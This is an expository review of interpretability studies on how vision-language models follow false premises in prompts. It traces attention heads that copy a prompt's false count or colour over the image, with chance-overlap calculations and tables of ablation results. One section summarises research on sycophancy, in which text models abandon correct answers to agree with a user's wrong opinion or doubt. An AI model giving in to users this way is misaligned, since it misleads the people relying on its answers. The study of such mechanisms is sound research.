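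A model can attend more to the image without making more use of it. Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025) found in *See What You Are Told* that models such as LLaVA-1.5-7B give a lot of attention to a few image tokens that are unrelated to the word in question and stay the same whether that word is "knife" or "cup". These tokens' vectors have extremely large values in a few fixed entries, the same ones as in the token that marks the start of the text. When the researchers removed these image tokens, the quality of the answers hardly changed. When they moved the surplus attention in selected heads to other parts of the image, the models did better on a range of tasks. The effect of a 0.121 increase could therefore be large or very small, depending on which image tokens receive the attention.

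*PlaM* (2026), which proposes a way of merging models to improve their use of images, similarly treats greater image attention mass as a sign that a model relies more on the image, but not as a guarantee that it reasons better. The evidence from false statements in a model's own reasoning is less favourable. Lyu and colleagues found that doubling the weight on image tokens barely helped models recover from such statements.

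Averaging over a whole layer can also hide what individual heads do. Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Role-Break in Attention Heads*, measured where each head in LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B attends when the model produces a true or a hallucinated word. The link between image attention and hallucination reversed between yes-or-no questions and captions. Even within one task, more image attention went with hallucination in some heads and with accuracy in others. They could predict hallucinations from the separate heads, but less accurately when they averaged the heads in each layer.

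They also divided the text into the system prompt, the user's prompt and what the model had already written. Rudman and colleagues put all text in one group, so some of the attention that moved to the image in LLaVA-OneVision could have come from the model's own earlier words rather than from the false prompt.

LLaVA-OneVision has the largest increase in image attention and the largest improvement on ordinary counting questions, while Janus-Pro has the smallest increase in image attention and does slightly worse on those questions. With only three models, this ordering could easily be a coincidence.

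### Where the top heads attend

Rudman and colleagues also plotted the attention of the highest-scoring PIH head in each model, averaged over all samples:

- In LLaVA-OneVision, L0H3 attends almost entirely to text. Most of its attention lies along the diagonal of the plot, which means that each token attends mainly to itself or its close neighbours.
- In Qwen2-VL, L0H3 shows the same diagonal over the text but also attends to image tokens, including those at the edge of the image sequence.
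- In Janus-Pro, L0H20 attends mostly to image tokens and has almost no diagonal over the text.

The researchers hypothesize that removing L0H3 from LLaVA-OneVision disrupts copying without harming image processing, because the head hardly attends to the image. Other heads may then attend more to the image, which would explain why this model improves most, but the researchers consider the plots inconclusive.

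Janus-Pro's pattern is the hardest to reconcile with the idea that the heads carry the prompt's number. A head can only move information from the positions it attends to, and L0H20 attends mostly to the image. Removing it may change how the model represents the image, which would then affect the competition between the image and the prompt.

The plots may exaggerate the contrast because they combine the attention to nearly all the image tokens into a single column. Janus-Pro's image encoder divides a picture of 384 × 384 pixels into 576 patches of 16 × 16 pixels. A head with no bias toward image tokens, spreading its attention evenly over 576 image tokens and 30 text tokens, would still put 95% of it on the image. The plots also cover only one head per model, while the changes in the answers come from removing three or ten heads together.

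### What could cause the differences?

Rudman and colleagues say they don't know why removing the heads affects copying differently in each model. They suggest the models' architecture, patterns in the selected heads, and training data as possible causes.

Architecture could explain some of the differences between the models. LLaVA-OneVision and Janus-Pro use versions of the SigLIP image encoder, while Qwen2-VL uses a different type. The results of the colour task split the same way. Before the removal, the first two models kept the prompt's form in over 90% of answers, and Qwen2-VL did so in only 40%. But the models also differ in how they connect the encoder to the backbone and in their training data, so this pattern doesn't show that the encoder is the cause. The backbone can't fully explain the differences, because LLaVA-OneVision and Qwen2-VL both use Qwen2 but have different profiles.

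Training could directly affect the form of an answer. A model trained on many captions beginning "The image shows two" will tend to write numbers as words, regardless of what its heads do with the prompt. LLaVA-OneVision already tended to write numbers as words before the researchers removed any heads.

Comparing the models is also difficult because the researchers removed ten heads from two of them and only three from Qwen2-VL. They warn that the heads and the effects of removing them may not carry over to models much larger than 7 billion parameters.

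## Does the mechanism come from the language model?

The heads that carry a false count into the answer probably come from the language model. In *Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, Rudman and colleagues base their evidence on a comparison between models, and did not test the heads in a language model that had never been trained on images. Qwen2-VL and LLaVA-OneVision both use the Qwen2 backbone. They have different image encoders and training, but five of the ten highest-scoring heads are the same in both: L0H3, L0H6, L0H11, L0H24 and L11H15. Janus-Pro, which uses DeepSeek-LLM, shares only L0H24 with them.

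The match is closest at the top of the lists, where all three of Qwen2-VL's PIH heads are among LLaVA-OneVision's top four.

### How much overlap would chance give?

Rudman and colleagues don't calculate how many heads would match by chance, but their lists contain enough information to do it. Two random sets of ten from Qwen2's 784 heads would share, on average,

10 × 10 / 784 ≈ 0.13 heads.

This makes five look more surprising than it is, because heads in the first layer may matter in many models for reasons unrelated to a common backbone. A stricter calculation looks only at the 28 heads in layer 0, where LLaVA-OneVision has seven of its ten and Qwen2-VL has five. Random sets of those sizes would share, on average,

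7 × 5 / 28 = 1.25 heads.

The models share four. The probability of at least four matches is about 0.8%, and this leaves out L11H15, which also matches.

The 0.8% is approximate because it treats the heads as independent. In the next version of the model, which keeps Qwen2's architecture, the 28 heads in a layer share four sets of keys and values, according to the *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024). These vectors determine where a head attends and what information it retrieves. If one head matters, others that share its keys and values may be more likely to matter too, which would change the probability but not the average of 1.25.

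Janus-Pro's single match is unremarkable. It has two heads in layer 0, and by chance these would match about 0.4 of LLaVA-OneVision's seven.

### What the shared heads show

The overlap is good evidence that the same inherited heads matter in both models. Rudman and colleagues conclude that the hallucinations come mainly from language-model heads, not from vision-specific parts. This partly follows from the models' design, since the image encoder doesn't receive the prompt and so can't pass on the word "four".

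The overlap does not establish when the heads acquired this role. They may have had it in Qwen2 before any training on images. Alternatively, because both developers started from the same weights, similar training on images could have given the same heads a new role in both models.

The lists also differ in ways that a shared backbone can't explain. Removing L0H26 corrects 30.2% of answers in LLaVA-OneVision. The head isn't in Qwen2-VL's top ten, so removing it there corrects at most 5.5%. Later training must have changed either what this head does or how much the rest of the model depends on it. Removing the PIH heads also changes the wording of the two models' answers differently.

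All of this evidence comes from one pair of models, but other pairs are available. *Retrieval Heads Meet Vision* (2026) compares Qwen2.5-VL-7B with InternVL3-8B, which both use Qwen2.5-7B, and Qwen3-VL-8B with InternVL3.5-8B, which both use Qwen3-8B. The paper is about how models find information in images, but the same pairs would suit a study of false premises.

### Does further training keep existing circuits?

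To support the view that the mechanism comes from the language model, Rudman and colleagues cite evidence that further training tends to strengthen circuits a model already has. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Shaham and colleagues, 2024) compared the text model Llama-7B with three models made by training it further. Vicuna-7B was trained on conversations, and Goat-7B and FLoat-7B on arithmetic.

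Each model read a description of what was in seven boxes and then had to name the object in one of them. In Llama-7B, the researchers found 72 attention heads that together perform this task. Some pass along the position of the correct box in the text, and others use that position to fetch the object. The researchers removed all heads except these 72 from each of the four models by mean ablation.

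| Model | Accuracy of the whole model (%) | Accuracy with only Llama-7B's 72 heads (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | 66 | 66 |
| Vicuna-7B | 67 | 65 |
| Goat-7B | 82 | 73 |
| FLoat-7B | 82 | 72 |

Random sets of 72 heads scored 1% or less. In the two arithmetic models, Goat-7B and FLoat-7B, the original 72 heads alone did better than all of Llama-7B, so training had improved the existing circuit. Training had also added heads to the circuit. When Prakash and colleagues searched each model separately, they found circuits of 175 heads that contained most of the original 72.

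This makes it plausible that Qwen2's heads kept their roles in both vision-language models. But all the training in this study was on text, and learning to use images may change a model more. For example, *Can Retrieval Heads See Images?* shows that in Gemma 3 12B, vision-language training brought new heads into the group most active in text retrieval.

The copying heads that Feucht and colleagues found in text models developed without any training on images. Heads that copy meaning were concentrated in the early-middle layers, while heads that copy single tokens were more scattered and more common in late layers. L11H15 is at a plausible depth for copying meaning, but the many PIH heads in layer 0 fit neither pattern. In OLMo-2-7B, one of those text models, some of the main meaning-copying heads had copied single tokens earlier in training, so L0H3's role may also have changed over time.

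### False premises in text models

Several studies of text models have found heads that make the models follow false statements. *Overthinking the Truth* (2023) gave models examples with wrong labels. Some heads in the later layers attended to the wrong labels in similar examples and made the model more likely to repeat them. Removing these heads reduced the effect, while removing random heads barely helped.

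In *Whispers that Shake Foundations*, Yuan, Cao and colleagues (2024) studied questions with false premises, such as one that assumes Albert Einstein won the 1920 Nobel Prize in Physics, when he won the 1921 prize. Llama-2-13B answered only 24.3% of these questions correctly, even though the researchers used only facts it got right when asked directly.

To find the attention heads responsible, researchers replaced the false year in the question with "XX" and reran it. They then copied one head's output from this run into the original run, held the other heads fixed, and measured the effect on the true answer. In the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, the most influential heads were mostly in the first 16 of 32 layers. Constraining about 1% of the heads raised accuracy by nearly 20%.

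Yuan and colleagues show the attention of two of these heads, in the second and sixth layers. Both attend mainly to the current token and its neighbours, as L0H3 does in LLaVA-OneVision. The similarity is suggestive, but many early heads may attend this way, whether or not they are involved with false premises. The conflict also differs, because the prompt in their study contradicts the model's stored knowledge rather than an image.

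### How a user's opinion reaches the answer

In *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when a user states a wrong opinion. They gave Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B multiple-choice science questions and added a sentence such as "I believe the answer is (B)", where B was wrong. They kept only the questions that a model answered correctly without the opinion and incorrectly with it.

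The researchers then copied the state at the answer position from the run without the opinion into the run with it, one layer at a time. In Llama, this began to restore the right answer at about layer 12. For comparison, they left out the opinion and swapped the letters of two options, which also changes the letter of the right answer. Copying the state then had almost no effect before layer 17. The user's opinion therefore reaches the answer position several layers before the model retrieves an answer.

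A few attention heads before layer 17 carry the user's opinion. When Chen and colleagues replaced the outputs of the four strongest heads in Llama with their outputs from a run without the opinion, the share of answers that agreed with the user fell from 100% to 13.5%. Replacing ten heads reduced it to 18.6% in Mistral and 23.0% in Gemma. Zero-ablating a single head raised accuracy under a false opinion by up to 44 points in Llama, 16 in Mistral and 18 in Gemma. It lowered accuracy without an opinion by at most 6 points.

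Chen and colleagues conclude that these heads carry a reference to the user's preferred answer, which later layers use to find the answer itself. The heads don't simply copy a word, since eight of Llama's top ten were the same when the user described the wrong answer without using any of its words, for example by calling hydrogen the lightest and most abundant element. Moving a head's output to an unrelated question also did little to make the model give the first question's wrong answer. If some PIH heads carry a similar reference, that could explain why the attention plots show no clear peak at the number.

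Chen and colleagues also ran the test on the version of Llama-3.1-8B that had not yet been trained to follow instructions, a comparison that is missing for the PIH heads. Seven of the ten strongest opinion heads were the same in both versions. The ten strongest in the later version had an average effect of 0.116, on a scale where 1 fully restores the original answer, compared with 0.051 for the same heads before that training. The effect of the heads that retrieve answers hardly changed, at 0.118 and 0.117. So the mechanism already existed in the original model, and later training more than doubled its strength.

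These heads are at a similar relative depth to only some of the PIH heads. Layer 12 of Llama's 32 is at about the same relative depth as L11H15 in Qwen2, but much later than L0H3. Chen and colleagues patched heads only at the answer position, so they would have missed an early head that acts on the false word itself. Yuan and colleagues used a method that could detect such heads, and they found more of them in early layers.

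### When the user only expresses doubt

Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, studied a different kind of pressure, in which the user replied, "I don't think that's right, are you sure?" after Gemma-3-4B or Llama-3.2-3B had answered a question. They trained simple classifiers to tell from each attention head's output whether the model was giving in. The most informative heads were in the middle layers and attended strongly to the user's disagreement.

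Next, they shifted the outputs of these heads away from the pattern associated with giving in. The share of correct answers the model abandoned fell from 40.7% to 34.4% in Gemma and from 51.7% to 25.0% in Llama. A random shift also reduced Llama's rate, to 42.7%, so the specific direction accounts for only part of the improvement. On two other sets of questions, the reductions ranged from 1 to 8 percentage points.

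Genadi and colleagues' result is weaker evidence about where the PIH heads come from. They tested Gemma-3-4B only on text, but it is itself a vision-language model. The user in their test also expresses doubt without suggesting another answer, so there is no false content to copy. When Chen and colleagues tested similar expressions of doubt in Llama-3.1-8B, only four of the top ten heads were the same as when the user proposed a specific wrong answer, and several of the others seemed to suppress the model's original answer. So even within one text model, giving in to doubt and adopting a stated falsehood depend largely on different heads.

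### Does training on images add its own bias?

Training on images could also make a model more likely to accept what the prompt suggests. *System-Mediated Attention Imbalances Make Vision-Language Models Say Yes* (Chan, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) examines one such tendency, answering yes too often. On HallusionBench, a set of questions about images, LLaVA-1.5-7B answered yes to 89.8% of the questions, although yes was correct for only 42.2%.

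The researchers suspected the system tokens, which are everything that comes before the image, including general instructions to the model. Earlier studies had found that these often receive over 70% of a model's attention while contributing little information. In the last 8 of the model's 32 layers, Chan and colleagues removed all this attention and divided it between the image and the question in proportion to what each already had:

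α′ = α + α_system · α / (α_image + α_text)

Here α is the original share of the image or the text, and α′ is its new share. If the system tokens originally had 70%, the image 20% and the text 10%, the new shares would be about 67% for the image and 33% for the text.

The share of yes answers fell to 59.6%, and accuracy rose from 45.6% to 53.3%. Accuracy reached 58.0% when all the attention went to the text and 51.5% when it all went to the image. Moving attention from the text to the image raised accuracy only to 47.2%. So the model was attending too little to the question in these layers, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that training on images simply makes models attend too much to text.

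The effect was similar in LLaVA-NeXT-7B, which uses the same language model, Vicuna, with improved training. It was inconsistent in the 13-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5, and in Qwen2-VL the gains never exceeded 0.5%. Chan and colleagues speculate that Qwen2-VL allocates attention better because its developers trained the encoder and the backbone together. But Qwen2-VL also has a different backbone, and the researchers didn't test any text-only models, so training on images may not be the cause.

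The finding may also have little to do with false premises. On NaturalBench, another set of questions about images, the same change raised accuracy by 5.8 points when the answers were yes or no, but by only 0.4 points when they were A or B.

### Separate circuits for text and images

Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *Same Task, Different Circuits*, give a better reason to doubt that a vision-language model simply reuses what its backbone learned from text. They tested Qwen2-VL-7B, Pixtral-12B and Gemma-3-12B on five tasks, each in a text version and an image version. In the counting task, for example, a model had to count the bananas in either a list of words or a picture.

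For each version, the researchers looked for a circuit, the smallest set of attention heads and perceptron neurons that preserved more than 80% of the model's performance. The text and image circuits overlapped by an average of 18%, on a scale where 0% is the overlap expected by chance and 100% is a perfect match. The overlap was close to zero for the components that process the list or picture, 12% for those that process the question, and 38% for those at the answer position.

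Different components could still do the same job. When Nikankin and colleagues swapped the parts of the two circuits that process the question, or the parts at the answer position, performance hardly changed. Swapping the parts that process the list or picture caused a large drop.

Because a false premise is part of the question, a model might process "the four waterlilies" in much the same way whether it has a picture or a written list, but with mostly different heads in each case. If so, the studies of text models could correctly describe what the PIH heads do without showing which heads do it in a vision-language model.

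Nikankin and colleagues also found that the model's representations of an image come to resemble those of the equivalent text only in later layers, too late to have much effect on the tokens that follow. Copying these later representations back into earlier layers closed about a third of the accuracy gap between the image and text versions. The delay could help explain why a false prompt can override the image, since the prompt's "four" is usable from the first layer. If so, the heads that carry the false number could come from the language model, even if they override the image because the model is slow to convert it into a usable form. The study didn't include false premises, so it doesn't test this explanation directly.

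### Testing the heads without an image

The most direct test would be to remove heads L0H3, L0H6 and L11H15 from the original Qwen2. A written list of three waterlilies could replace the picture, and the prompt could ask the model to describe four. For the test to work, the model with its heads intact would have to count the list correctly when asked directly, but follow the false number in the prompt often enough that any correction from removing the heads could be measured.

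Researchers could run the same test on the backbones of the two vision-language models. *Text Capability Loss in Vision-Language Adaptation* (2026) shows that this is practical by extracting the backbones of models in the LLaVA-OneVision and Qwen2.5-VL families and running them as ordinary text models, without changing their outputs on text.

If removing the heads corrected the count in the original Qwen2, the heads must have had this role before any training on images. If it corrected the count only in the two later backbones, training on images probably gave them the role. If it corrected the count in none of the three, the result would be harder to interpret, because Nikankin and colleagues' results suggest that a model may use other heads when the objects are in a list.

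## Do other model families resolve conflicts with the same circuit?

Other model families handle related conflicts with attention heads that have similar functions at similar depths. But the details differ between families, and no study has shown that these heads also make the answer follow a false prompt. Rudman and colleagues looked for PIH heads in only three models. Other researchers have traced conflicts inside a wider range of models, mostly conflicts between a caption and an image or between an image and a stored prior.

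Each of these conflicts resembles a false prompt in one respect. A wrong caption is also text that disagrees with the image. A stored prior isn't in the prompt, but it competes with the image for the answer, as "four" does in "Describe the four waterlilies."

### When a caption contradicts the image

In *How Do Vision-Language Models Process Conflicting Information Across Modalities?*, Hua, Yun and Pavlick (2025) paired pictures with wrong captions, such as a dog with the caption "A photo of a cat". They asked models to report either what the image showed or what the caption said. The pictures came from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet100, Pascal VOC and CUB-Color, a set of bird pictures in which each bird has one main colour. The researchers tested LLaVA-1.5, InstructBLIP, Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA-OneVision, each with about 7 billion parameters.

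Almost all the models did worse with both sources than with only the one they were asked about, and most of their wrong answers came from the other source. But the models favored different sources. InstructBLIP and LLaVA-OneVision had far more trouble reporting the caption than the image. Qwen2.5-VL often gave the caption's answer when asked about the image in the two CIFAR datasets, but was balanced on the others. LLaVA-1.5 tended to follow the caption on ImageNet100 and CUB-Color.

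LLaVA-OneVision's preference for images is surprising because the same model repeated the prompt's false colour in 99% of its answers in Rudman and colleagues' colour test. The difference may arise because a model can ignore a caption when the question is about the image, whereas the false word in "Describe the purple banana" is part of the request. A model's behaviour with wrong captions is a poor predictor of how it will treat a false premise.

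Hua and colleagues also tested whether the models had lost information from one of the sources. They trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers applied to a model's internal states, to recover the image's label and the caption's label. On Pascal VOC, both probes were very accurate after the early layers, whichever source the question was about. A probe that predicted whether the image and caption agreed became accurate later and was nearly perfect in the last layers. So the models' internal states contain both answers and a signal that they disagree. Probes can't show that a model uses this information, and the wrong answers suggest that it often doesn't.

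The researchers then sorted the internal states into clusters and measured how well the clusters matched the image labels and the caption labels. In Qwen2.5-VL, the clusters for CIFAR-100 matched the captions even when the question was about the image. For Pascal VOC, where the model did well, they matched whichever source the question named. Across all models, datasets and questions, the size of the difference between the image and caption matches had a correlation of 0.94 with accuracy. A high correlation is partly expected, because the states came from the last layer, where the model has largely settled on an answer.

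### Router heads and promotion heads

To find components that cause the choice, Hua and colleagues multiplied the output of one head at a time in Qwen2.5-VL by values from −10 to 10. They did this only at the last token of the prompt, using 100 mismatched pairs from Pascal VOC and asking both questions about each. They describe three heads in detail:

- L11H14 is a router head. Strengthening it makes the model more likely to report whichever source the question is about.
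- L19H26 is an image promotion head. Strengthening it favours the image's answer, whatever the question.
- L13H26 is a caption promotion head, which favours the caption's answer in the same way.

Multiplying L11H14's output by 10 improved accuracy on both questions in every collection except CUB-Color, so this head has a similar effect across different kinds of pictures. But a tenfold increase takes a head far outside its normal range, so the experiment is better evidence of what the head can do than of what it usually does.

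Either type of head could be involved in prompt-induced hallucination. A caption promotion head might also promote a false number in the prompt. A router head might fail to respond to the words "in the image", which should direct the model to the picture. Hua and colleagues didn't test false premises, so these are only possibilities.

The similar numbering of L11H14 and L11H15 is probably not meaningful, because Qwen2.5-VL has a different backbone from Qwen2-VL and LLaVA-OneVision, the two models in which L11H15 is a high-scoring head.

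### When an image contradicts what the model knows

Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *When Seeing Overrides Knowing*, studied conflicts with stored knowledge in LLaVA-NeXT-7B and Gemma-3-12B. They built a dataset, WHOOPS-AHA!, of 500 pictures of absurd scenes, each paired with an unfinished sentence. Vankadaru and DuTell later used this dataset, including the picture of a pirate with an eagle on his shoulder.

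One of the sentences is "The wolf is howling at the". Without an image, the probability that the next word is "moon" is 78% in LLaVA-NeXT and about 100% in Gemma-3. When the models are given a picture of a wolf howling at the sun, that probability falls to 17% in LLaVA-NeXT and 0.02% in Gemma-3, and "sun" becomes more likely than "moon" in both. Over the whole dataset, the models still ranked the answer from stored knowledge above the one from the image in about a quarter of cases.

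Ortu and colleagues applied the logit lens to the output of each component at the last token to see which of the two answers it favoured. In LLaVA-NeXT, the attention layers mostly favoured the image's answer, most strongly in the last four layers. The multilayer perceptrons more often favoured stored knowledge, particularly in the upper layers.

Only a few heads strongly favoured either the image or stored knowledge, and most of them were in the final layers. The researchers selected the 20 heads that most favoured each side. The heads that favoured the image gave about 60% of their attention to image tokens. The heads that favoured stored knowledge gave them less than 30%, and the average for all heads was 22%. The researchers could shift the models' answers towards stored knowledge by reducing the image-favouring heads' attention to the image or increasing the knowledge-favouring heads'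 attention to the text.

A multilayer perceptron can supply a stored prior such as "moon" from the model's weights, but only an attention head can copy a false number such as "four" from earlier in the prompt. Attention heads are therefore likely to matter more for false prompts than for stored priors, and the heads that favour stored knowledge aren't necessarily the ones that copy a false number.

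### The blue strawberry

Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, tested necessity more directly in five models from three families: Qwen2.5-VL with 3 and 7 billion parameters, LLaVA-NeXT with 7 billion, and Google's PaliGemma with 3 and 10 billion. The researchers showed each model an object in the wrong colour, such as a blue strawberry, and asked what colour it was either "here", where the right answer is blue, or "usually", where it is red.

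When the question was about the picture, or when the picture had its normal colours, the models were right 86 to 96% of the time. When the picture was recoloured and the question asked for the usual colour, accuracy fell to 18% for Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the lowest score, and 56% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the highest, mostly because the models named the colour in the picture.

The pictures came from Visual CounterFact, which Rudman and colleagues also used for their colour test. In that test, models repeated the prompt's false colour in 80 to 99% of answers. A colour stated in the prompt therefore seems much more likely than a remembered one to override the image, although the two studies used different models.

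To find the components involved, Lietzow and colleagues kept only the pictures for which a model answered both questions correctly, between 73 and 212 out of 467. They ran each model on the same picture with both questions and copied one component's output from the first run into the second, then from the second into the first. They measured the effect with a restoration score:

R = (Δ_patched − Δ_target) / (Δ_source − Δ_target)

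Here Δ is the model's score for "red" minus its score for "blue". The source is the run that supplies the copied output, and the target is the run that receives it. A value of 1 means the copying moved the target all the way to the source's preference, and 0 means it had no effect.

Suppose that Δ is 3 for the "usually" question, so the model prefers red, and −5 for the "here" question, so it prefers blue. If copying one head's output from the "here" run into the "usually" run lowers Δ from 3 to 1, the score is

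(1 − 3) / (−5 − 3) = 0.25.

If copying the same head's output in the other direction raises Δ from −5 to −4.6, the score is

(−4.6 + 5) / (3 + 5) = 0.05.

This head would do more to bring the image's answer into the "usually" run than to bring the remembered answer into the "here" run. Lietzow and colleagues found this kind of imbalance in all five models. When they copied the whole residual stream at the answer position, half the answers switched to the image's colour 3 to 19 layers earlier than half switched to the remembered colour. Most of the change in each model happened within 7 to 16 layers, starting 52 to 76% of the way through its layers.

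### Removing the heads behind the remembered answer

Lietzow and colleagues then selected the heads whose restoration scores were more than two standard deviations from zero on the main axis of variation. They called a head promoting if it moved the answer towards the source run in both directions, and suppressing if it did the opposite. Together, the two types made up 2.5 to 4.8% of each model's heads. That share is small partly because of the cutoff, since about 4.6% of values in a normal distribution lie more than two standard deviations from the mean.

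The ablation results are stronger evidence that a few heads matter. The researchers set the outputs of the promoting heads to zero at the answer position and counted how many answers switched to the competing colour.

| Model | Heads removed | Remembered answers switched (%) | Image-based answers switched (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 9 of 576 | 84.9 | 1.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 21 of 784 | 68.4 | 2.4 |
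| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 24 of 1,024 | 75.0 | 7.5 |
| PaliGemma-3B | 8 of 208 | 95.9 | 0.8 |
| PaliGemma-10B | 12 of 672 | 88.7 | 1.7 |

Removing 1.6 to 3.8% of the heads changed most remembered answers to the colour in the picture. Lietzow and colleagues don't report an ablation of random heads. Removing the suppressing heads, which were fewer, switched at most 19% of the remembered answers.

The models divide this work differently among their components. In PaliGemma-3B, removing the single head L15H7 switched 58.7% of remembered answers. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, removing any single head switched at most 9.4%, and most of the answers that changed did so only when the researchers removed the heads together. In Qwen2.5-VL-3B, removing three perceptron layers switched 74.0% of remembered answers, nearly as many as removing the heads. The LLaVA-NeXT and PaliGemma models had no perceptron layers of this kind.

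Lietzow and colleagues conclude that models answer from the image by default and need a few heads to override it. The experiment doesn't fully support calling this a default, because the picture was the same in both runs and only the question changed. The search would therefore find heads that respond to the word "usually". Without them, a model might not process the question as one about strawberries in general.

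The researchers acknowledge this problem and also ran the search in reverse, keeping the question the same and changing the picture. Removing the promoting heads that this search found switched 40.6% of image-based answers in Qwen2.5-VL-3B and 32.1% in LLaVA-NeXT, but only 1.8% in PaliGemma-10B. So image-based answers can also depend on particular heads, at least in some models, though less than remembered answers do.

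The promoting heads also play a role in conflicts that don't involve colour. Lietzow and colleagues repeated the search on 42 of the absurd pictures from WHOOPS, such as a snowplow clearing sand, and found 66 of the original 74 promoting heads again. Removing the heads found in this search switched 38 to 59% of remembered answers and 4 to 14% of image-based ones. These figures rest on only 17 to 33 usable pictures per model, and in LLaVA-NeXT the difference between the two rates could be due to chance.

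As with the PIH heads, removing a few heads makes a model answer from the image. But 72 of the 74 promoting heads are in the second half of their model, while many of the PIH heads are in the first layer. Part of this difference comes from the methods. Rudman and colleagues removed each head's normal output at every position, while Lietzow and colleagues changed heads only at the answer position. They would therefore have missed a head that acts earlier, at the word in the prompt.

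### Two ways to route information

Lietzow and colleagues divide the heads they found into two groups. Writing heads put the answer word directly into the output, while routing heads, which tend to come earlier, change which information flows onward.

To tell them apart, the researchers took the difference between a head's outputs for the two questions and converted it into scores for words. In every model, a few late heads had the picture's colour among the 20 top-ranked words in over 80% of examples. Most of the other heads almost never did, though they also affected the answer. Lietzow and colleagues infer that these other heads route information. This is partly an argument by elimination, since a head that affects the answer without writing an answer word could be doing something else.

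In all three families, routing came before writing, but the routing worked in two ways. In Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA-NeXT, the heads shifted their attention, giving image tokens an average of 19 to 24 percentage points more when the question was about the picture than when it was about the usual colour. In PaliGemma, the heads gave image tokens 50 to 90% of their attention for either question, and the average difference was close to zero, so the tokens they attended to must have carried different information for the two questions.

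PaliGemma's design may explain this. It lets image tokens attend to the prompt, so their representations can already reflect the question. InstructBLIP's image tokens also depend on the prompt, because the module that produces them reads the instruction. In models like these, a false "four" could change how the model represents the waterlilies. That can't happen in LLaVA-OneVision or Qwen2-VL, where the image tokens are fixed before the model processes the prompt.

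The word "router" also refers to different heads in different studies. Hua and colleagues and Lietzow and colleagues both changed heads at the last token in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, but they studied different kinds of conflict and used different search methods. None of the three heads that Hua and colleagues describe is among the 29 that Lietzow and colleagues selected, though the closest match, L19H26, is in the same layer as three of the 29. Hua and colleagues described only a few examples, so other heads may overlap.

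### When does the image's evidence reach the answer?

Vankadaru and DuTell made the broadest comparison, with eleven open models from eight architectures. Some handle images quite differently from the models above. Fuyu has no image encoder and feeds image patches straight into the backbone. Emu3 turns images into tokens from the same vocabulary as its text. Llama-3.2 reads the image encoder's output through cross-attention layers instead of placing image tokens in the sequence.

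To follow the evidence through a model, the researchers made a grayscale copy of each picture, which weakens the evidence for the unexpected object. They ran the model on both versions. Then they copied internal states from the grayscale run into the normal run, one eighth of the layers at a time, at either the image tokens or the answer position. If the copied states reproduced the grayscale run's weaker preference for "eagle", that part of the model was carrying the evidence.

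In LLaVA-1.5-7B, copying the image tokens' states in the first eighth of the layers reproduced the whole effect, while copying the state at the answer position reproduced none of it. In the fifth eighth, copying the image tokens' states reproduced 79% of the effect and copying the answer position's state reproduced 32%. In the sixth, the percentages were 45% and 71%. By the last eighth, nearly all the evidence was at the answer position. The two percentages crossed 58% of the way through the model.

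Evidence from the image has to reach the last position, where the model produces its answer, but the depth at which this crossing happens can differ between models. The table gives this depth for each model, along with the share of image-based answers that changed to the expected one when the researchers removed 20 heads.

| Model | How the image enters | Crossing depth (%) | Answers reversed, selected heads (%) | Answers reversed, random heads (%) |
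|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | encoder and projector | 57 | 11.8 | 0.0–0.7 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | encoder and projector | 58 | 10.5 | 0.0–1.4 |
| BakLLaVA-7B | encoder and projector | 59 | 14.7 | 0.7–3.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | encoder and projector | 73 | 7.3 | 1.8–2.4 |
| InstructBLIP-7B | encoder and prompt-reading module | 55 | 8.7 | 0.0–1.9 |
| Idefics2-8B | encoder and compressing module | 57 | 4.1 | 0.0–2.4 |
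| LFM2-VL-3B | encoder, mostly convolutional backbone | 66 | 21.1 | 0.0–1.3 |
| Fuyu-8B | patches without an encoder | 74 | 11.5 | 0.0–0.8 |
| Emu3 | image tokens in the text vocabulary | 68 | 25.2 | 0.7–6.5 |
| Llama-3.2-11B | cross-attention layers | 53 | 6.5 | 0.0–1.9 |
| Gemma-3-12B | encoder, pooled tokens | 59 | 1.8 | 0.0 |

All eleven crossings fall between 53 and 74% of depth. Vankadaru and DuTell had predicted a narrower range of 55 to 70%, but 5 of the 15 models they eventually measured fell outside it, with the earliest at 45%. The depth also depends on the method, since the crossing came 4 to 19 percentage points later when they replaced the grayscale copy with a different picture of the same scene. The models are therefore only roughly similar. Despite large differences in design, evidence from the image usually reaches the answer position somewhat past the middle of the network.

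The route the evidence takes varies much more between models. The evidence can go directly from the image to the answer position or pass through the question tokens. In the test with a different picture of the same scene, copying states at the question tokens reproduced at most 4% of the effect in Fuyu, 23% in LLaVA-1.5 and 60% in Gemma-3.

This difference could matter for false prompts, because the false word is one of the question tokens. In Gemma-3, the evidence for three waterlilies might interact with the word "four" at that token, well before the answer position. In Fuyu, the two might not interact until the answer position. If so, researchers would have to look for the conflict in different places in the two models. Vankadaru and DuTell didn't put false premises in the question, so this remains untested.

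### The heads that write the image's answer

The 20 heads in the table are those whose output most directly favoured the image's answer over the expected one. Ortu and colleagues chose theirs in a similar way. Vankadaru and DuTell selected the heads using half of the pictures and tested them on the other half by mean ablation at the answer position. In seven of the eight architectures, ablating these heads reversed 4 to 25% of image-based answers, more than ablating any of the random groups of heads from the same layers.

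Gemma-3 was the exception, partly because of how its heads were selected. Ten of the 20 selected heads were in the first layer, and removing all 20 had little effect on the answers. The researchers then estimated how much removing each head would change the answer, including through its effect on later layers, and ranked the heads by that estimate. The new heads were between layers 27 and 47 of 48. Removing them reversed 7.4% of image-based answers, compared with at most 2.5% for random heads. In the larger Gemma-3-27B, removing heads chosen this way weakened the preference for the image's answer but reversed only 3 of 160 answers.

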